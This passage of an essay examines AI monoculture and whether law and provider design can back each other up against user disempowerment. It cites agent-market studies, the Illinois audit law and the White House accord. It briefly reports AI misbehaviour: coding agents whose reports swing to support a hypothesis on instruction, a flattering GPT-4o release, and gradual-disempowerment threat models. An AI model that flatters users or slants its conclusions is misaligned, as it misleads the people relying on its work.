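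The agents crowded together on the first day, before they had any history to learn from. Models from all three providers chose the same company most often out of the 20 available, and it received up to 38 of the 50 requests. The market then partly corrected this. In the standard setting, where every agent used OpenAI's model, the three most popular companies' share of first choices fell from 79% to 42% over the month, still more than twice the 18% expected from random choice. The average price paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit.

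Dividing the agents among the three providers had no clear effect. Telling the agents how much capacity each company had left reduced the final concentration by about a third and roughly doubled the customers' gains. Changing the information that models receive may therefore protect people more than using a variety of models.

Ezaki and colleagues gave all 50 agents almost identical instructions, which real companies would not do, so they treat the crowding on the first day as a worst case. They also found that markets run entirely by Claude agents stayed less concentrated than the others when agents had many companies to choose from, so the choice of model makes some difference.

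In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found far more variety in the work of AI research assistants. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Both produced estimates broadly similar to the humans'.

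Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but 90% of its reports concluded that the hypothesis was supported, up from 10%. Varied methods offered little protection against a shared instruction about what to conclude. A provider's system prompt is also a shared instruction, and it reaches every user of the product.

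### Noticing a change that happens to everyone

If a provider changes its assistant for all users at once, nobody is left on the old version for comparison. Suppose users express regret about a message in 5 of every 10,000 conversations before an update and in 6 afterwards. The update may have caused the increase, but the approach of Valentine's Day may have caused it instead. Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining the year-long rise in disempowering conversations with Claude.

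A staged release solves much of this problem. The provider gives the update to randomly chosen users and leaves the others on the old version for a while. If regret rises equally in both groups, something other than the update is probably the cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 5 to 6 in 10,000 conversations, the provider would need about 860,000 conversations in each group. ChatGPT could supply these very quickly, but an outside researcher could not easily collect them.

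Staged releases can miss harms. OpenAI tried the flattering GPT-4o on a small share of users first, and they seemed to like it. Providers also can't compare the old and new versions once everyone has the update. To find harms that take months to develop, such as growing dependence, a provider would have to keep some users on the old version that long, which might deny them a real improvement.

When national rules differ, researchers can make comparisons that the provider did not plan. If Chile required assistants to hand personal decisions back to users and Peru did not, researchers could compare how regret changed in the two countries over the same period. If regret fell by 2 per 10,000 conversations in Chile and by 0.5 in Peru, that would suggest that the rule accounted for 1.5 of Chile's fall. This assumes that regret would otherwise have changed by similar amounts in both countries, which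 is less certain than with randomly chosen groups. If the provider applied Chile's rule worldwide, researchers could no longer make this comparison.

Hedden and Raghavan, by contrast, suggest that monoculture could make discrimination easier to find and remove, because all the results come from one algorithm instead of a complicated mixture. This is probably true of faults that appear in a model's answers. An auditor can give a single assistant thousands of invented disputes and count how often it sides with the user. But finding out how those answers affect people over a year requires comparing them with people who didn't receive the answers.

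Uniformity can also prevent people from discovering something better. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture, and they tested it in a simulation where 1,000 people took turns choosing between two options of unknown quality. Each person picked whichever option had the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, an early run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option permanently. Splitting people into groups that could not see one another's results made society as a whole more likely to work out which option was better.

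There may be several good ways for an assistant to hand back a personal decision, such as asking a question, offering three contrasting drafts or suggesting a night's sleep. If every provider copied the method that did best in an early trial, nobody might learn that another worked better. But Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms already experiment deliberately. Although central control makes uniformity easy, a provider could test all three methods at once on different users.

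### How quickly a central fix has to come

Defenders of central control can reply that it also allows the fastest correction. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while a legislature might take years to amend a bad law. Faster correction can offset the harm of affecting more people. A faulty law that affects 100 million people for two years causes 73 billion person-days of exposure. A fault that affects a billion people reaches the same total in 73 days, so a provider that noticed and fixed it sooner would do less harm than the law.

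Users would probably notice faults that are obvious, unpleasant and quick to appear. They report an outage within minutes. They also noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa and GPT-4o's extravagant praise, and readily agreed that something was wrong. A worldwide switch is most useful in these cases, provided that the company still has a better version to restore.

Slight flattery by an assistant could go unnoticed for much longer, because many users enjoy it. If competing assistants flatter just as much, users also have no more honest assistant to compare it with. Providers can find it just as hard to see harm to people who don't use the assistant. If an employer rejects an applicant on an assistant's advice, the applicant can't rate that advice and may not know that the employer used an assistant.

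The changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be slower still. Workers' share of national income might fall over a decade as thousands of employers each reasonably decided to automate, and economists might argue for years about the cause. An engineer could restore last month's model overnight, but that would not bring back the jobs or the bargaining power they gave workers.

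## Whether law and design can back each other up

Law might protect people's influence over the economy where design can't, and design might protect people whose governments can't make a provider obey. For one lever to serve as a backup for the other, it has to meet three conditions:

1. It covers people or harms that the first lever misses.
2. It acts before the harm becomes hard to undo.
3. It does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

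The first condition rules out some pairings. For example, no design change could replace a tax on AI revenue. But a law could replace a provider's voluntary policy of handing personal decisions back to users if the provider dropped that policy.

Whether the law can respond in time depends on the harm. A provider can withdraw a flattering model far sooner than a court could rule on it. Workers would lose bargaining power slowly enough for a legislature to respond, provided it acts while voters can still pressure it.

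### The chance that both fail

The third condition is easier to judge with numbers. Let p be the chance that design fails to protect a group of users in a given year, q the chance that law fails to protect them, and r the correlation between the two failures. Then

P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is the chance that both fail by coincidence. The second adds the effect of shared causes of failure. If p is 0.1, q is 0.3 and r is 0.25, the result is 0.03 + 0.25 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.064. These figures and those in the table are invented.

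| Correlation (r) | Both fail | Chance that law fails if design has failed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 0.51 | 10% | 100% |

If the correlation between design failures and legal failures is 0.25, the law is still worth having, because it cuts the chance that users have no protection from 10% to 6.4%. That is about half the benefit of a law that fails independently of design. At 0.51, the highest correlation possible with these failure rates, the law fails every time design does, so it adds no protection.

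Several things could make law and design fail together. Many users enjoy flattery, so a provider may lose customers by removing it and a politician may win few votes by banning it. A provider's home government would be unlikely to enforce a law requiring a safeguard that it had pressed the provider to drop. A regulator that relied on a provider's tests would miss whatever those tests missed, and another provider's tests might not help much if they missed the same problems.

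A failure of design could also make a law more likely, by causing a scandal. The EU's ban on AI systems that undress people followed the Grok scandal, but a chatbot that slightly flatters its users is less likely to prompt a law.

### Shifting the burden

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that checks between social systems, such as governments regulating markets and public opinion restraining governments, will be enough to prevent human disempowerment. Influence between systems can harm people as easily as protect them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that relying on one system to restrain another may only shift the burden onto the restraining system and make it more vulnerable.

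The main example is redistribution. If AI took most jobs and the government supported everyone with payments from AI profits, it would no longer need its citizens' taxes, so they would lose economic influence over it. It would also gain economic leverage over them because they would need its payments. Their remaining influence would depend on keeping the government responsive, although it would have its own reasons to replace people with AI.

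Regulating culture raises a similar problem. A government that decides which AI-made material is acceptable gains power over how citizens understand the world. Giving citizens more control over the government would reduce this danger but would also make the government more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture.

The same reasoning can apply to reliance on AI providers. Suppose legislators see that the leading assistants already hand personal decisions back to users, and decide that a regulator doesn't need staff to test them. At first, users are as safe as before. But the providers now have nearly all the data and expertise, so officials who later want to write a law will need their help. If this raised the chance of law failing from 0.3 to 0.6, law and design would fail together 6% of the time even if their failures were independent, which is almost as much damage as a correlation of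 0.25 would do. The EU's trouble staffing its AI Office suggests that governments would struggle to rebuild this expertise quickly.

Providers could also shift the burden to the law. If a law set a minimum test for sycophancy, a provider might close its team studying the problem, leaving users with only the protection the test provided.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that such arrangements can backfire but don't estimate how often. Governments have regulated food and medicines for over a century without gaining this kind of power over people. That may be because they still needed those people as workers and taxpayers, a dependence that AI could weaken.

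### Safeguards that keep regulators away

Companies can also use safeguards to influence the law directly. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine six technologies and practices that AI companies present as protecting the public. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to escape copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes existing law less burdensome or harder to enforce, from change, which influences what the law becomes. He thought of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that technical safeguards can serve the same purpose.

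| Safeguard | How companies present it | How it can weaken or shape regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Privacy and security | Supports the argument that privacy law doesn't cover the data |
| Training on users' own devices | Privacy and shared benefits | Makes it harder to inspect the data or trace its source |
| Synthetic (computer-generated) data | Less bias, more privacy | Avoids rules on consent and copyright |
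| Open-source models | Innovation and research | Supports requests for exemptions |
| Safety evaluations | Scientific rigour | Favour voluntary commitments over binding rules |
| Alignment by other AI systems | Safety without constant human labour | Obscures who did the work and who is liable |

A safeguard can work as promised and still have these effects. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, using encryption so that neither company saw the other's customer records. The encryption protected the records, but it also let Google track people's shopping in more detail while saying that it wasn't sharing personal information.

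Google made a similar argument when the EU consulted on the AI Act in 2021. It wanted the EU to prioritize privacy technologies, and warned that these would make it hard to show regulators that its datasets met the Act's requirements. It also asked the EU to exclude open-source software. The final Act exempts many open-source systems but has no explicit exemption for privacy technologies.

The argument about evaluations is the most relevant to a voluntary change in an assistant's behaviour. Several companies have promised to add specific protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability level. Yew and Judge think it is convenient for companies to claim both that evaluations are rigorous enough for the public to trust these promises and that they are too new for legislators to build laws on. In 2024 Anthropic wrote of SB 1047, a California safety bill, that the newness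 of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Both claims could be true, because a test may be good enough to guide engineers who can replace it next month but too crude to put in a statute. In August 2024, Anthropic told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so it did not simply oppose the bill.

Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the safeguards are ineffective. They analyse how companies describe the technologies and what legal purpose these could serve, mostly from public statements and consultation responses. This method can show that a company had a motive and made an argument, but not that the argument changed a law. For instance, GitHub and Hugging Face also campaigned for an open-source exemption in the AI Act, so the EU might have granted one without Google's request. Yew and Judge also don't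 compare their six cases with others in which a safeguard led to stricter regulation.

None of the six is about an assistant's advice on personal decisions. But a provider could plausibly tell legislators that no law is needed because its assistant already leaves such decisions to users. If the provider later reversed that policy to win back customers, design and law would both have failed for the same commercial reason.

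### A voluntary accord and an audit law

Two American measures from 2026 treat companies' own safeguards differently. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. In July, Illinois had enacted a law that requires large developers to hire independent auditors. It passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

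| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody legally; Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models hacking into systems | Single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
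| Who checks | An internal team, an external auditor and a committee of the board | An independent auditor every year, whose redacted report goes to state officials and the public |
| When outside checks begin | Companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2028 |
| What happens on breach | The accord sets no penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

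The accord's main advantage is speed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed on the date for hiring auditors. They also said they would aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027. If they keep to these dates, outside auditors will be at work a year before Illinois requires them.

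Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and methods. The agreement's four commitments also don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so the public may never learn them.

Illinois gives auditors more independence. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all the material it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor. Yew and Judge compare company-backed evaluations to credit rating agencies, which had a reason to give good ratings because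 the banks they rated paid them. The Illinois rules reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

A more basic weakness is that each developer writes much of the standard it has to meet. The law requires each company to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, but lets the company set its own thresholds. According to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, the auditor reviews whether developers comply with their own policies. A company can therefore pass more easily by promising less.

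Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and they are small. A fine of $3 million is 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the largest. A company may worry more about publishing a bad audit than about the fine.

The Illinois law could still help people elsewhere. California and New York have similar laws, though neither requires an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three together a de facto national standard, because developers operate the same models nationwide. Developers also offer many of these models abroad, so improvements prompted by an audit could spread there too, as with the EU's risk assessments.

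Neither measure was meant to prevent the kinds of disempowerment that concern Kulveit and colleagues or Sharma and colleagues. Small harms to many users would not count as a catastrophe under the Illinois definition, and neither measure limits how many jobs an employer may automate. They are examples of how law and companies' own safeguards can affect each other, but they don't meet the first condition for a backup against disempowerment.

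### Whether safeguards lead to law or replace it

Defenders of voluntary safeguards can argue that such safeguards make good laws easier to write. Some AI companies were publishing safety frameworks and system cards, which describe how a new model was tested, before any state required them. Legislators in Illinois therefore knew that companies could do this, and they turned these practices into legal duties. Developers can use a system card to meet the law's requirement for a transparency report.

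The same could happen with personal decisions. A legislature would struggle to define them from scratch, but a provider that had trained its assistant to hand them back to users would have thousands of examples and know how often the assistant made mistakes. Legislators could use that experience to write a narrower, more workable rule.

Legally required audits could give an AI provider a reason to keep its safeguards. Without a law, a manager who needs to cut costs can close the team that tests for sycophancy and hope nobody notices. If an auditor has to report every year on whether the company keeps its promises, closing the team becomes riskier, and employees who want to keep it have a stronger argument.

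The accord leaves room for its steps to become law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A critic could reply that this sentence lets the companies look ready for regulation while postponing it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that the White House chose a light approach as calls for stricter rules grew.

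The Illinois law fits both accounts. Lawmakers may have learned from the companies what was feasible, or the companies' existing practices may have limited what lawmakers were willing to demand. What happens next could help decide between the two.

Congress may provide some evidence on whether law and design can back each other up. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If companies cite the accord to argue against binding audits and Congress drops them, that would support Yew and Judge's view. If Congress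 instead makes the accord's audits compulsory and allows states to go further, that would support the opposing view.

Even then, other causes would be hard to rule out. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A stricter law might therefore be more a result of the election than of the accord.

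State laws could allow a better comparison. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test approaches for Congress to build on (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He opposes a provision that would override state laws for three years, because he considers that a very long time in AI. The provision would also leave researchers with fewer laws to compare.

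Researchers can also compare the companies' frameworks from before and after January 2028, when Illinois can start punishing companies that break their own frameworks. If companies remove specific promises shortly beforehand, the law will have weakened the safeguards it was meant to secure. If they keep those promises and correct the faults that auditors find, the audits are probably giving them a reason to do so.

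An experiment could test the effect on legislators more directly. Researchers could give state legislators the same evidence that assistants write people's personal messages for them, and tell a randomly chosen half that one large provider has already added a safeguard to its assistant. All would then say whether they supported a law and mark up a draft of it. If those who heard about the safeguard supported the law less, the safeguard would be replacing regulation. If they supported it at least as much and wrote clearer definitions, the safeguard would be helping them regulate.
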